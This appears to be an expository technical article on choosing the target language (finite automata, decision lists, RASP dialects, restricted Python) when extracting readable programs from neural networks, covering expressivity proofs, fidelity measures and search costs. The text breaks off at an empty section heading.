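# Choosing the target language for programs extracted from neural networks

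## What a target language is and what choosing one decides

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights, which a training procedure sets by repeatedly correcting them on examples. A well-trained network gives right answers, but a reader cannot see from its weights how it gets them. Extraction means producing a program that does the same job as the network in a form a person can read, either code or a table of rules. An analyst can extract a program by querying the network, reading its internal states or rewriting its weights. All three methods require someone to decide first what kind of program would count as an answer. The target language is the restricted language that the extracted program must use.

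Extracting programs from neural networks predates today's language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, compares the current search for circuits (sets of components that together carry out one behaviour) with work in the 1990s that turned small networks into finite-state machines. *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (Merrill and Tsilivis, 2022) still has much the same aim, to produce a discrete machine that captures the behaviour of an opaque network and is easier to interpret.

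### A network for running parity, and the machine that replaces it

Suppose a network receives a string of bits one at a time and must output 1 whenever the number of 1s so far is odd, and 0 whenever it is even. Van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, trained a recurrent neural network on this task. A recurrent network keeps a hidden state, a list of numbers that it updates after every symbol:

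h_t = f(h_{t−1}, x_t), y_t = g(h_t)

Here x_t is the symbol at step t, h_t is the hidden state after that symbol, and y_t is the output. The hidden state contains everything the network retains about earlier symbols. The network had 100 units, so its hidden state was a list of 100 numbers. Its training data were all bit strings of up to ten symbols. Networks trained this way on short strings could still produce correct outputs for strings of up to 10,000 symbols.

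To extract a program, van Rossem and Saxe started from the network's initial hidden state and fed in a 0 and, separately, a 1. They treated each resulting list of numbers as a new state with an arrow leading to it, then repeated this from every new state. When two strings led to exactly the same list, they counted one state, because the network can't treat the two strings differently from that point on. The process ends when every arrow leads to a state already found. The result is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads one symbol at a time and uses a table to move between states. The smallest such machine for running parity has two states.

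| Current state | Output | Next state after 0 | Next state after 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0 | Even | Odd |
| Odd | 1 | Odd | Even |

The machine first extracted from the network had many more than two states, because the network used many different hidden states for "even" and many for "odd". Van Rossem and Saxe reduced it to two states with Hopcroft's algorithm, a standard procedure that merges states that give the same outputs for every further input.

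They also extracted machines during training. At one stage the machine was a complete tree, with a separate state for every string. A complete tree for strings of up to ten bits has 2,047 nodes. Such a machine is a valid finite automaton and fits the training data, but it only lists answers and has no rule for an eleventh bit. The two-state machine, which does contain the rule, is written in the same target language.

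### The parts of a transformer

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, processes all positions of the input together in a series of layers. It has no hidden state that passes from one symbol to the next. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) concisely describes the transformer's parts.

Each input symbol, or token, starts as a list of numbers that encodes the symbol and its position. Attention moves information between positions. An attention head computes a query at each position and compares it with the keys computed at every position. The comparisons become weights that add up to one, and the head outputs the weighted average of a third quantity, the values. In GPT-type models, a position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. The per-position layer, or multilayer perceptron (MLP), is a small network that transforms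 the information at each position separately and cannot move it between positions.

Attention heads and MLPs communicate through the residual stream, the running list of numbers at each position. Each component takes its input from the stream and adds its output back. Several components may write to the same part of the stream, which makes it hard to tell what one component passed to another, as Friedman and colleagues point out.

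An automaton is a poorer fit for a one-layer transformer trained on subtraction with remainders. Van Rossem and Saxe looked for the same merging of states in this model and found no clear sign of it in the hidden representations, although the attention patterns did merge. This is one small model on one task, but it is a reason to consider the architecture as well as the task when choosing a language.

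### Agreement in outputs and agreement in steps

Behavioural fidelity is the share of test inputs on which the program and the network give the same output, so it doesn't measure whether they agree on other inputs. If every test string has ten bits or fewer, the 2,047-state tree and the two-state machine both score 100%.

Mechanistic faithfulness is agreement between the program's intermediate steps and the network's internal ones. For example, two programs can compute the parity of four bits in different ways. One reads the bits from left to right and flips its answer at each 1. The other computes the parity of the first two bits, then the parity of the last two, and outputs 1 if they differ. The programs agree on all sixteen inputs, so comparing outputs cannot show which program's steps resemble the network's.

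An intervention can distinguish a network that works by halves from one that works from left to right. Suppose the analyst believes that some component holds the parity of the last two bits. That parity is 0 for input 1011, whose correct output is 1, and it is 1 for input 0001. The analyst runs the network on 1011 but overwrites the component with its value from the run on 0001. If the network works by halves, its output should change to 0. If it works from left to right, no component holds that parity, and over many such swaps the predicted changes will fail to appear.

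*Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops the general theory of these swaps, which are called interchange interventions. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the program and the network agree. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that the program is an exact abstraction of the network at 100% and an approximate one below that. The test is informative only when the swap is local. Overwriting the entire hidden state of a recurrent network has the same effect as changing the beginning of the string, so it shows nothing that an ordinary input would not.

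Terminology varies across the literature. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, draw the same distinction but call its two sides behavioural and explanatory faithfulness. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, call an extraction "causally faithful" when its "match accuracy" is at least 90%. Match accuracy is the share of inputs on which the simplified program makes the same predictions as the original model, so it measures behavioural fidelity. The term "causally faithful" has some basis because their method uses interventions to decide what to remove, but the 90% does not measure how well the program matches the model's internal steps.

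### Primitives, rules of combination and size

In *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis*, Chaudhuri describes a domain-specific language as a set of symbolic modules with well-defined meanings, plus combinators for putting them together. The modules are the primitives, or built-in operations, such as addition, a comparison or "select matching positions". The combinators determine which primitives may feed into which, and whether the program may loop or branch. For extraction, a language also needs a measure of program size, such as the number of states, rules or operations. Without one, the analyst has no basis for preferring the two-state parity machine to the tree.

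The language's list of primitives affects how simply a program can be written. If the list includes "remainder after division by two", a program can compute parity in one line by adding up the bits and taking the remainder. Otherwise, it has to build the alternation between even and odd from other primitives. The MIPS system in *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024), which turns recurrent networks into Python, uses a fixed list of ten operators for its general formula search.

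Four families of language recur in the literature on extraction and interpretable models.

- A finite automaton consists of states and a table of moves, as in the parity example. Its current state is its only memory.
- A decision list is an ordered series of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies gives the answer. To account for any one answer, a reader needs that rule and the fact that the rules above it did not apply.
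- RASP is a language of whole-sequence operations modelled on the transformer: select positions, aggregate their values, apply a function at each position. It has several dialects, such as C-RASP and D-RASP, which permit different operations.
- A small part of Python usually means a fixed template, for instance a loop over the input, with short formulas in the open places. A programmer can run the result and step through it with an ordinary debugger.

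### Three example functions

Three functions serve as examples for all four families.

Parity is 1 when a string contains an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise. The string 10110 has three 1s, so its parity is 1. Changing any single bit changes the parity.

Majority is 1 when a string contains more 1s than 0s and 0 otherwise, so a tie gives 0. The string 10110 has three 1s and two 0s, so its majority is 1. The order of the bits doesn't matter, and changing a single bit can change the result only when the counts are close. The difference between the two counts can be as large as the length of the string.

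The third function takes a string of opening and closing brackets. It outputs 1 if every closing bracket has an earlier opening partner, every opening bracket is closed by the end, and no more than four are ever open at once. The string (()(())) passes, with three open at its deepest point. The string ())( fails because its second closing bracket has no partner, and ((((())))) fails because it goes five deep. The order of the brackets matters a great deal, but the number to track never needs to exceed four. In formal language theory, these strings form a Dyck language of bounded depth. Huang and colleagues include both majority and bounded-depth brackets in their test tasks.

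### Why the choice comes before the search

An analyst wants a language that contains the right program, that a computer can search in reasonable time, and whose programs a person can follow. Expressiveness, the set of functions that programs in the language can compute, comes first because a search cannot find a program the language does not contain. For example, no finite automaton computes majority at every length, because the lead of 1s over 0s can grow without limit while the number of states is fixed. A search among automata will at best return one that is correct only up to some length, and if the test strings are short, the fidelity score will not reveal the error.

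One remedy is an unrestricted language such as Python, but the number of candidate programs makes it hard to search. Even for automata that read bits and output a bit, there are 64 ways to fill in the table for two states and more than 300 million for five, though many of them compute the same function. Gulwani, Polozov and Singh (2017) note in *Program Synthesis*, a survey of automatic program construction, that the number of programs grows exponentially with their size in any non-trivial language. They recommend a space large enough to include the programs of interest but restrictive enough to search efficiently. They report that the best system of the time for finding shorter versions of existing code could explore a space of 10^79 programs, while discovering an expert's version of MD5, a common checksum function, would have meant exploring a space of 10^5943.

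A richer language can make the search for a program fail as well as slow it down. In *Overfitting in Synthesis*, Padhi, Millstein and colleagues (2019) gave five program-synthesis tools a series of increasingly rich grammars, from one with simple equalities up to one with division and remainders. Each tool received a logical specification and had to find a program in the grammar that met it. Richer grammars let the tools solve some new problems but made them fail on many that they had solved with a poorer grammar. Padhi and colleagues attribute part of this loss to overfitting. A richer grammar contains more programs that fit the examples seen so far but are wrong elsewhere, and the tool has to refute them one by one. They prove that the potential for overfitting increases with the grammar's expressiveness.

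Their tools worked from specifications rather than networks, so the result does not transfer directly to extraction. In extraction, examples are easy to get because the network can be run on any input. The network's internal states can also serve as something like a trace, a step-by-step record of a computation, which Gulwani and colleagues rate as more informative than inputs and outputs alone. But many programs will still fit any finite set of examples. A single example can leave millions of candidates even in FlashFill, a spreadsheet feature that infers text edits from examples and uses a language designed for that purpose. A language that can express every program gives the search very little help in choosing among the candidates. Chaudhuri therefore treats the language as an inductive bias, a preference among hypotheses that a person supplies before any data come in.

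Making a language more expressive does not always make its programs harder to read. Chaudhuri notes that with well-chosen primitives, even a short program can express a complex computation. But a primitive that does too much can hide how the network works. If a language had "majority" as a primitive, the extracted program for majority would be one word long and would not show how the network counts.

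These dependencies suggest an order of work. The analyst first checks which candidate languages can express the behaviour and how large the programs would be, since this can rule out a language before any computing time is spent on it. The analyst then estimates how many programs the search would have to consider. The third step is to extract a program, in more than one language if the budget allows, and compare the results for fidelity, size and readability. The last step is diagnosis, which matters most when an extraction has failed or looks too good. The fault may lie with the network, the search or the language, and if it lies with the language, the analyst has to choose again.

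## Checking which languages can express the behaviour

Whether a language can express a behaviour depends partly on whether the program must be correct for inputs of every length or only up to some limit. There are finitely many bit strings up to a fixed length, so some automaton and some decision list will always compute the function, though they may be large. Without a limit, some languages cannot express certain behaviours at all.

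The table shows which languages can express each of the three example functions. Two rows cover dialects of RASP: B-RASP, whose variables hold only true or false, and C-RASP, which can also count. The decision lists test single positions ("the third bit is 1"). The Python programs read the string once in a loop and may store an integer.

| Target language | Parity | Majority | Brackets at most four deep |
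|---|---|---|---|
| Finite automaton | Yes: 2 states | Not at every length, because the lead has no limit; up to length n, 2n+1 states are enough | Yes: 5 live states and a reject state |
| Decision list | Fixed length only; ten bits take 512 full-length rules and a default | Fixed length only; for ten bits, 210 rules of six tests each and a default are enough | Fixed length only; for ten symbols, 41 full-length rules and a default are enough |
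| Original RASP | Yes: count the 1s, then take the remainder at each position | Yes: compare two counts | Yes: compare running counts |
| B-RASP | No: parity is not star-free | No: majority is not even regular | Yes: cancel matched pairs in four rounds |
| C-RASP | No: on strings of 1s, every position-free program settles on one answer | Yes: compare two counts | Yes: count the violations |
| Python with a loop | Yes: flip one stored bit | Yes: store the lead | Yes: store the depth and check its range |

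### Automata and decision lists

Parity needs both states of the machine for running parity, since a machine with one state gives the same output for every string.

Decision lists handle parity badly. If every rule tests fewer than n bits, the first rule that at least one string satisfies leaves some bit untested. Flipping that bit gives a second string that also satisfies the rule but has the opposite parity. The rule gives both strings the same answer, so it is wrong about one of them, and no later rule can correct it. If every rule tests all n bits, each rule covers exactly one string. The default can cover all the even strings, which leaves one rule for each odd string, or 2^(n−1) rules. For n = 10, that is 512 rules and a default.

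This argument holds only for tests on single positions. A list with a ready-made parity test would need only one rule and a default.

No finite automaton can compute majority for inputs of every length, because it would need a separate state for each possible lead of 1s over 0s, and the lead can grow without limit. For example, if three 1s and five 1s led to the same state, the automaton would give the same output after three more 0s, even though the first input would then be a tie and the second would still have a majority of 1s. If inputs have at most n bits, the lead lies between −n and n, so a counter with 2n+1 states is enough. A decision list can compute majority on ten bits with one rule for each of the 210 sets of six positions ("if these six are all 1, output 1") and a default output of 0.

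For the brackets, an automaton stores how many are open, from zero to four, and moves to a reject state if a bracket closes when none are open or a fifth opens while four are open. It needs all six states because a suffix of closing brackets that completes one string will not complete another with a different number open, and no suffix completes a rejected string. A simple decision list has one full-length rule for each valid string, so it has 41 rules at length ten and 9,842 at length twenty.

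### Original RASP and B-RASP

The original RASP (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) expresses all three functions, partly because it assumes more than a real transformer provides. *Counting Like Transformers* (Yang and Chiang, 2024) lists three such assumptions: attention spreads its weight equally over the best-scoring positions, selectors may use any two-place test, such as x < y, and the per-position function may be any computable function.

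The last assumption makes parity easy to express. One aggregation gives the share of 1s in the string, and a per-position function multiplies that share by the length n and takes the remainder after division by two. But that function must switch its answer every time the share moves by 1/n, which becomes harder for an MLP as strings get longer. So the fact that original RASP can express a behaviour is only weak evidence that a trained transformer could work this way. D-RASP also allows arbitrary per-position functions, although Huang, Bakalova and colleagues prove that a fragment of it with rounded values and no position variable matches C-RASP exactly.

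B-RASP is much stricter. From each position, its attention operation finds the leftmost or rightmost position that meets a condition and copies a true/false value from there, or returns a default if no position qualifies. *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (Yang, Chiang and Angluin, 2023) proves that B-RASP programs recognise exactly the star-free languages. These are the sets of strings built from single symbols by union, concatenation and complement, without an operator for unlimited repetition. Transformers recognise exactly the same class of languages when each head attends to exactly one position, no position may attend to itself, and there are no position embeddings.

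Automata give an easier way to check a particular function. A regular language is star-free if its smallest automaton is counter-free, which means that no string, when repeated, takes the machine through a cycle of two or more states. The parity machine fails because the symbol 1 takes it from even to odd and back. The bracket machine passes. Repeating a string with unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets eventually puts the machine in the reject state, where it stays. A string with equal numbers either returns the machine to the state it started in or puts it in the reject state. Majority has no finite automaton, so it cannot be star-free either.

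Yang and colleagues give a B-RASP program for brackets nested at most two deep. It marks every opening bracket immediately followed by a closing one, along with that closing bracket. It then checks that, among the unmarked brackets, each opening bracket is immediately followed by a closing one and each closing bracket is immediately preceded by an opening one. On (()()) the program marks the two inner pairs, and the outer brackets match. On ((())) it marks the innermost pair, and the first bracket then fails the check because the next unmarked bracket is another opening one. The technique extends to any fixed depth, so four rounds of cancellation handle the example function.

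Position embeddings enlarge the class of expressible languages. Yang and colleagues show that with a version of the usual sinusoidal embeddings, the class becomes exactly the regular languages in AC⁰, the set of problems that circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve. This adds the language of even-length strings, but parity is outside AC⁰, so its cell in the table stays the same.

### C-RASP and the parity argument

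In C-RASP, information moves between positions only through counting. A program can count the positions up to the current one at which some condition holds, add, subtract and compare counts, and combine the resulting true/false values. Majority takes two counts and one comparison. For brackets, Yang and Chiang give a program that recognises balanced strings of any depth, and one extra condition limits the depth to four:

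```
open(i)    = number of "(" up to position i
close(i)   = number of ")" up to position i
bad(i)     = close(i) > open(i)  or  open(i) − close(i) > 4
badcount   = number of positions where bad holds
accept if badcount = 0 and open = close at the last position
```

C-RASP is also close to the transformer architecture. Yang and Chiang show how to compile every C-RASP program into a transformer with ordinary soft attention, and how to translate transformers with fixed numerical precision and no positional encodings back into C-RASP. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026) restates a theorem that programs with k levels of nested counting recognise the same languages as fixed-precision transformers with k layers. The bracket program has two levels because it counts positions where a comparison of counts holds.

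*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang et al., 2024) proves that C-RASP cannot express parity. The proof starts with strings made only of 1s, where computing parity means deciding whether the length is odd. Every C-RASP program without positional tests gives the same answer for all such strings beyond some length.

A program with no counting can look only at the current symbol, which is always 1, so its answer never changes. Now take a program that counts the positions at which some simpler conditions hold, and suppose that those conditions have all settled by length m. From then on, each count either goes up by one at every step or stays where it is. A comparison between sums of such counts at length i then has the form

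(i − m)·c₁ + c₂ ≥ c,

where c₁, c₂ and c are constants. The left side is a straight line in i, so it crosses c at most once, and after that the comparison is always true or always false. The same reasoning applies at each further level of counting. A parity program would have to go on alternating forever, so it cannot exist.

Some versions of C-RASP also let a program check a position's remainder after division by a fixed number and look back a fixed distance. The remainder test would solve the problem for strings of 1s, so Huang, Yang and colleagues need a second step. They surround every 1 with a fixed number of 0s, which leaves the parity unchanged. With suitable padding, all the 1s have the same remainder and only 0s nearby, so the positional tests give the same result at every 1. Any parity program could then be converted into one without positional tests for plain strings of 1s, which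 the first step rules out.

This result depends on C-RASP counting only to the left. A program that can also count to the right can express parity, because the number of 1s is even exactly when there are none, or when some 1 has as many 1s up to and including it as after it. *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (2025) proves that counting in both directions expresses the same languages as a two-variable logic of majority statements, and Huang, Yang and colleagues note that parity is expressible in that logic. Left-only counting suits GPT-type models, in which each position uses only earlier ones. The "no" in the table may not hold for a transformer that attends in both directions.

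Neither B-RASP nor C-RASP contains the other. C-RASP can express majority, but B-RASP cannot. B-RASP can recognise strings of a, b and e in which the last symbol other than e is b, using one attention operation to find that symbol. Huang, Yang and colleagues prove that no C-RASP program recognises these strings, even with positional tests. The task is a simple model of a memory cell that must return the latest value written to it, so a network that tracks a most recent value is a poor candidate for C-RASP. In 2024 Yang and Chiang could say only that their logic seemed incomparable with the star-free class, but *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) states this as established.

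The exact version of C-RASP can matter for brackets too. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that a restricted class of programs with two levels of counting cannot recognise brackets of bounded depth, whatever the bound. The program above also has two levels, so the obstacle is the restricted form of the programs rather than the number of levels. An extraction tool may implement only a fragment of the language it is named after, and that fragment may not be able to express a behaviour that the full language can.

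### How well the verdicts predict trained transformers

These results concern which programs exist, but they do not establish what training will produce. Two sets of experiments show how often training outcomes agree with these results.

Huang, Yang and colleagues studied 17 regular languages. They found a C-RASP program with positional tests for 13 of them, including brackets nested at most four deep, and proved that no such program exists for the other four. They then trained transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of 101 to 150 symbols. The models succeeded on the 13 languages that have a program and failed on the other four.

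Altabaa and colleagues ran a harder test, with training lengths from 8 to 32 and test lengths up to 256. They compared seven theories of what transformers can do, including C-RASP and the star-free class. C-RASP's verdicts matched the outcome on 13 of 16 tasks, more than those of any other theory, and the star-free verdicts matched on 10. On the three example functions the results were mixed:

- Majority carried over from short strings to length 256, as C-RASP predicts and the star-free theory does not.
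- Parity failed even in training. With 65,536 training examples of eight bits, the models got only 49.7% to 59.1% of a training sample right, although just 256 such strings exist.
- Brackets at most four deep were learnable at every length when the training strings had that length, but no model trained on short strings stayed accurate up to length 256. Every theory that applied had classed the task as easy.

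The bracket results may not conflict, since one study tested at three times the training length and the other at eight times. But they show that a short program can exist even when a given transformer hasn't learned it.

C-RASP cannot express parity, and transformers do tend to fail at it, though perhaps for a different reason. Altabaa and colleagues suspect that the obstacle is optimisation, because a network limited only in what it can express at all lengths should still manage eight bits. Either way, this limitation of C-RASP matters little when the network is a transformer, which probably won't have learned parity, but it matters a great deal for a recurrent network like van Rossem and Saxe's, which did.

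The check can also wrongly rule out a behaviour that a trained network has learned. In one task, the model must find the most recent earlier occurrence of the current symbol and return the symbol that followed it. Altabaa and colleagues prove that C-RASP without positional tests cannot express this, yet their transformers learned it and extended it to length 256 in 5 of 27 configurations. Unlike real transformers, C-RASP has no attention that depends on a match between two positions. An analyst who suspects this kind of lookup should choose a dialect that includes it as a primitive.

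Altabaa and colleagues tested five pretrained language models on the majority task with step-by-step reasoning switched off. None solved it at 128 bits, although small transformers trained on the task could. What an architecture can do is therefore a poor guide to what a particular network can do, so the analyst has to test the network itself.

### Short in one language, very long in another

A language may contain the right program and still be a bad choice because the program is enormous. Suppose a network reads decimal digits and outputs the sum of the last five after each one. In Python this takes a few lines:

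```
window = [0, 0, 0, 0, 0]
for d in digits:
    window = window[1:] + [d]
    print(sum(window))
```

An automaton can do the same job, since it only has to store a fixed number of digits. If it produces its outputs on the transitions, it must store the previous four digits, which takes 10⁴ = 10,000 states. None of these states can be merged, because two different sequences of four stored digits will make at least one of the next four sums differ, even if the new digits are the same. If the outputs belong to the states, as in the table for running parity, the automaton needs 100,000 states. It is correct for inputs of every length, but it would be hard to tell from its table that it adds.

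Whether parity or majority has the smaller representation depends on the target language. The automaton for parity has two states at every length, while the automaton for majority grows in proportion to the length limit. In C-RASP, one short program computes majority at all lengths. For a version of parity with a bound k, however, *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) proves that formulas in two fragments of C-RASP must have a size at least proportional to k. So extracting a C-RASP program from a network that computes parity on short strings could succeed but return a program that grows with every extra bit.

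A C-RASP program can need to be exponentially larger than the attention head whose behaviour it reproduces. Altabaa and colleagues construct lookup tasks of increasing difficulty m, which require finding the key that matches a query. One ordinary attention head solves the task with a width proportional to m, but every C-RASP program that solves it has a size of at least about 2^m/m. At m = 20, that is more than 50,000, up to a constant factor.

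Restricting a language can make its programs longer even when it can still express the same behaviours. B-RASP programs may look both left and right, and each has an equivalent that looks only left. According to Altabaa and colleagues, the rewriting can make a formula exponentially longer. An analyst working on a GPT-type model might prefer the left-only form because it resembles the network, but should expect longer programs on some tasks.

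### Three tests to run on the network

The reasoning so far depends on the analyst knowing which function the network computes, but often the analyst knows only the task the network was trained for. Three quick tests on the network's outputs can narrow the choice of language before any extraction.

The analyst should first run the network on inputs longer than those in its training data. If it stays accurate, the analyst should look for a language in which one program can handle every length. A conjecture in the RASP literature links such success to the existence of a short program. If accuracy collapses just past the training length, results about what a language can express at all lengths no longer settle the choice of language, and a bounded counter or a decision list may describe the network better than the ideal algorithm does.

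A transformer with learned position embeddings may fail on long inputs simply because training never updated the later embeddings. Huang, Yang and colleagues avoided this by placing each training string at a random offset within a longer range of positions. Random test strings can also miss errors. Suppose a network for majority behaves like a counter that can't go above a lead of 20. Random strings of 100 bits seldom produce a lead much above that, so the network will look nearly perfect. A string of thirty 1s followed by twenty-nine 0s will expose the error, because the counter falls from 20 to −9 and the network outputs 0 when the correct answer is 1.

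The second test estimates how many states the network distinguishes. The analyst collects prefixes of up to L symbols, appends the same set of suffixes to each, and records the network's outputs. Two prefixes count as reaching different states if some suffix leads to different outputs. Repeating this for larger L shows how the number of states grows. If the network computes its function correctly and the suffixes are long enough to reveal every difference, the numbers are as follows.

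| Function | Distinguishable prefixes of up to L symbols |
|---|---|
| Parity | 2 |
| Brackets at most four deep | 6 once L reaches 4 |
| Sum of the last five digits | 10^L up to L = 4, then 10,000 |
| Majority | 2L + 1 |
| Repeating a whole bit string | 2^(L+1) − 1 |

If the number of distinguishable prefixes stops growing as the prefixes get longer, that suggests using an automaton, provided the automaton is small enough to read. Steady growth, as with majority, suggests a language with counters. Exponential growth that never levels off rules out both automata and C-RASP. Huang, Yang and colleagues prove that any C-RASP program can continue its computation over the next N symbols given only C·log N bits about the first N, where C depends only on the program. The program can therefore distinguish at most a polynomial number of prefixes, far fewer than copying arbitrary strings requires.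 The measured number is only an estimate, because testing too few suffixes makes it too low and occasional errors by the network make it too high.

When the number stops growing, the analyst can run a further check in seconds by feeding in 1, 11, 111 and so on, then repetitions of a few other short strings. If the outputs keep alternating, as they do for parity, B-RASP cannot express the function. If they keep alternating on repetitions of a single symbol, C-RASP without positional tests cannot express it either.

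The third test is to shuffle the input. Parity and majority depend only on how many 1s there are, so shuffling doesn't change the output. If a network's output stays the same when many strings are shuffled, the network is a good candidate for C-RASP or a loop with a counter, and the search can take counts as inputs instead of sequences. Shuffling can change whether brackets are balanced, because only 14 of the 70 ways to arrange four opening and four closing brackets are balanced.

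Unlike shuffling, flipping single bits can distinguish parity from majority. Altabaa and colleagues use average sensitivity, the expected number of bits in a random string whose flip would change the output. It equals the string's length for parity but grows only with the square root of the length for majority. For 101-bit strings, it is 101 for parity and about 8 for majority. An average sensitivity equal to the string's length also rules out any decision list whose rules each test fewer than all the bits, because every rule would leave a bit untested that changes the output.

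## Estimating how hard the search will be

The tests on the network's outputs may leave several languages possible. For a small language, a few lines of arithmetic show how large the search would be.

### Counting the candidates

Suppose shuffling the input never changes the network's output, so the analyst looks for a formula in two variables, the counts `ones` and `zeros`. Suppose also that the language has six one-argument operators (negate, absolute value, add one, double, halve and round down, and remainder after division by two) and four two-argument operators (addition, subtraction, multiplication, and "greater than", which gives 1 or 0). The length of an expression is the number of variables and operators in it. Majority is `ones > zeros`, which has length 3, and parity is `remainder(ones)`, which has length 2.

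Let N(L) be the number of expressions of length L. The two variables are the only expressions of length 1. Every longer expression has an operator at the top. If that operator takes one argument, the argument has length L−1. If it takes two, their lengths add up to L−1, and every split is possible. This gives

N(1) = 2

N(L) = 6·N(L−1) + 4·[N(1)·N(L−2) + N(2)·N(L−3) + … + N(L−2)·N(1)]

For example, N(3) = 6·12 + 4·(2·2) = 88. The table also shows the counts after removing one operator.

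| Length | Full language | Without multiplication | Without the remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 12 | 12 | 10 |
| 3 | 88 | 84 | 66 |
| 4 | 720 | 648 | 490 |
| 5 | 6,304 | 5,328 | 3,906 |

With v variables, u one-argument operators and b two-argument operators, each extra symbol eventually multiplies the number of expressions by u + 2√(bv), which is about 11.7 here. A fifth two-argument operator would raise this factor to 12.3, and a third variable would raise it to 12.9, so adding inputs also makes the search longer. A computer checking a million expressions per second would need less than a minute for length 9, about 15 hours for length 12 and more than two months for length 14.

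Neither parity nor majority uses multiplication, so removing it saves about 15% of the work at length 5 without making either program longer. Removing the remainder operator shrinks the search more, but parity then takes five symbols: `ones > double(halve(ones))`. A search in order of length might have to consider 4,474 expressions to find parity, instead of at most 14. For majority, the same removal slightly reduces the search, from 102 expressions up to length 3 to 78.

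A new primitive therefore adds candidates at every length but can shorten the program. At length 10, there are 323 million expressions without multiplication and 531 million with it. But if multiplication shortens the program from ten symbols to nine, the program is one of only 53 million expressions of that length. An operator that saves even one symbol can be worth adding, though the analyst usually doesn't know in advance which operators will shorten the program.

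Researchers who fit formulas to scientific data face the same problem. *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression* (2022) describes a method that generates every formula up to a maximum number of symbols from a chosen set of operators. *Optimal Inflationary Potentials* (2023) applies this method to cosmology, but its search had to stop at a length of about 8 or 9 symbols. The paper treats the choice of operators as a prior assumption and suggests repeating the search with different sets. However, *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length* (2025) points out that adding operators reduces the maximum length the search can reach with the same amount of computing.

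The recurrence counts expressions, many of which compute the same function, such as `ones + zeros` and `zeros + ones`. Equivalent expressions can also differ a lot in length. *Exhaustive Symbolic Integration* (2026) gives the example of (a + x)², which has length 4 if squaring is a primitive, while its expanded form has length 11. Removing duplicates saves time when testing candidates, but the search has to generate or recognise them first.

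There are n^(2n)·2^n tables with n states for automata that read bits and give a yes-or-no output. The six-state machine for brackets is one of about 139 billion. Each machine appears up to 120 times with the states other than the start renamed, so removing duplicates would still leave more than a billion.

### When the examples are fixed

The number of candidates alone does not determine how hard a search is, because some algorithms avoid trying them one by one. In *Learning Decision Lists*, Rivest (1987) studied lists of rules that each test at most k bits. With 50 bits and k = 2, there are 5,001 possible tests, including the empty test that always applies, and up to about 10^18,700 lists. But for any fixed k, his algorithm finds a list that fits the examples, if one exists, in time polynomial in the number of bits and examples.

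The algorithm looks for a test such that all the examples that pass it have the same answer. It makes that test the next rule, removes those examples and repeats. No choice can cause trouble later, because a list that fits all the examples also fits any subset of them. Rivest also gives a number of random examples that is large enough for the result to generalise:

m ≥ (1/ε)·(ln |F| + ln(1/δ))

Here |F| is the number of candidate functions, ε is the tolerated error rate and δ is the tolerated chance of exceeding that rate. A small network could label 4.3 million examples, which in the 50-bit case is enough for 99% confidence that every list fitting them is at least 99% accurate on inputs from the same distribution.

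The limit on rule length is essential. For majority on 50 bits, even the first rule must test at least 25 bits, and there are more than 10^21 tests of exactly that size. Rivest's algorithm also isn't guaranteed to find a short list, and finding the shortest one is NP-hard. If an algorithm could always solve an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, then every problem in a large class called NP could also be solved in polynomial time. Most computer scientists assume that this is impossible (P ≠ NP).

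Finding the smallest automaton that agrees with a fixed set of labelled strings is already NP-hard. Gold proved this in 1978 for machines with outputs on their transitions. In *Learning from Positive and Negative Examples* (2022), Lingg, de Oliveira Oliveira and Wolf found errors in two published adaptations of his proof to ordinary automata and gave a correct proof for two-symbol alphabets.

Settling for a slightly larger machine doesn't help in general. *The Minimum Consistent DFA Problem Cannot be Approximated within any Polynomial* (Pitt and Warmuth, 1993) proves that if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a machine with fewer than opt^k states, where opt is the size of the smallest one and k is any constant. Reducing an automaton that the analyst already has, as with the parity machine, is a different problem, and fast algorithms exist for it.

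*Learning deterministic finite-state machines from the prefixes of a single string* (Dumitru, Yoshinaka and Shinohara, 2026) reviews a proof by Zhang that shows where the difficulty comes from. The proof starts with a graph, a set of points with lines between some of them. The task is to colour the points with as few colours as possible, so that points joined by a line have different colours. This problem is NP-hard. Zhang turns each point and each line into an input symbol. For every line, the examples include two strings with opposite labels, each made of one of the line's end points followed by the line itself. The automaton must therefore be in different states after reading the two points. Points without a line between them may share a state, but the examples don't specify which of them should. The smallest automaton that fits the examples has exactly one more state than the smallest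 number of colours.

Dumitru and colleagues prove that the problem stays NP-hard when the examples are all the prefixes of a single string of bits. An analyst gets such examples by recording a network's yes-or-no output after every symbol of one long input. If the examples include every string up to some length, a polynomial-time algorithm exists, but the number of strings doubles with each extra symbol. Pitt and Warmuth cite a result by Angluin that the problem becomes NP-hard again if even a small fraction of those strings is missing.

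A similar result holds for formulas. *Symbolic Regression is NP-hard* (Virgolin and Pissis, 2022) proves that finding a formula that fits a table of data is NP-hard, as many researchers had already assumed. But all these results concern how the difficulty grows in the worst case, so some instances can still be easy. For example, a computer can try all 64 two-state automata on bits in an instant.

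Rivest also points out that a richer language can be easier to search. Finding an OR of at most three ANDs that fits the examples is NP-hard. Every such formula can be rewritten as an AND of ORs with at most three terms in each OR, and fitting a formula in this richer language takes only polynomial time. Padhi and colleagues saw richer grammars make their synthesis tools fail more often, but those tools had no special algorithm for the larger language. The rewritten formula may also be longer and harder to read.

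### What access to the network changes

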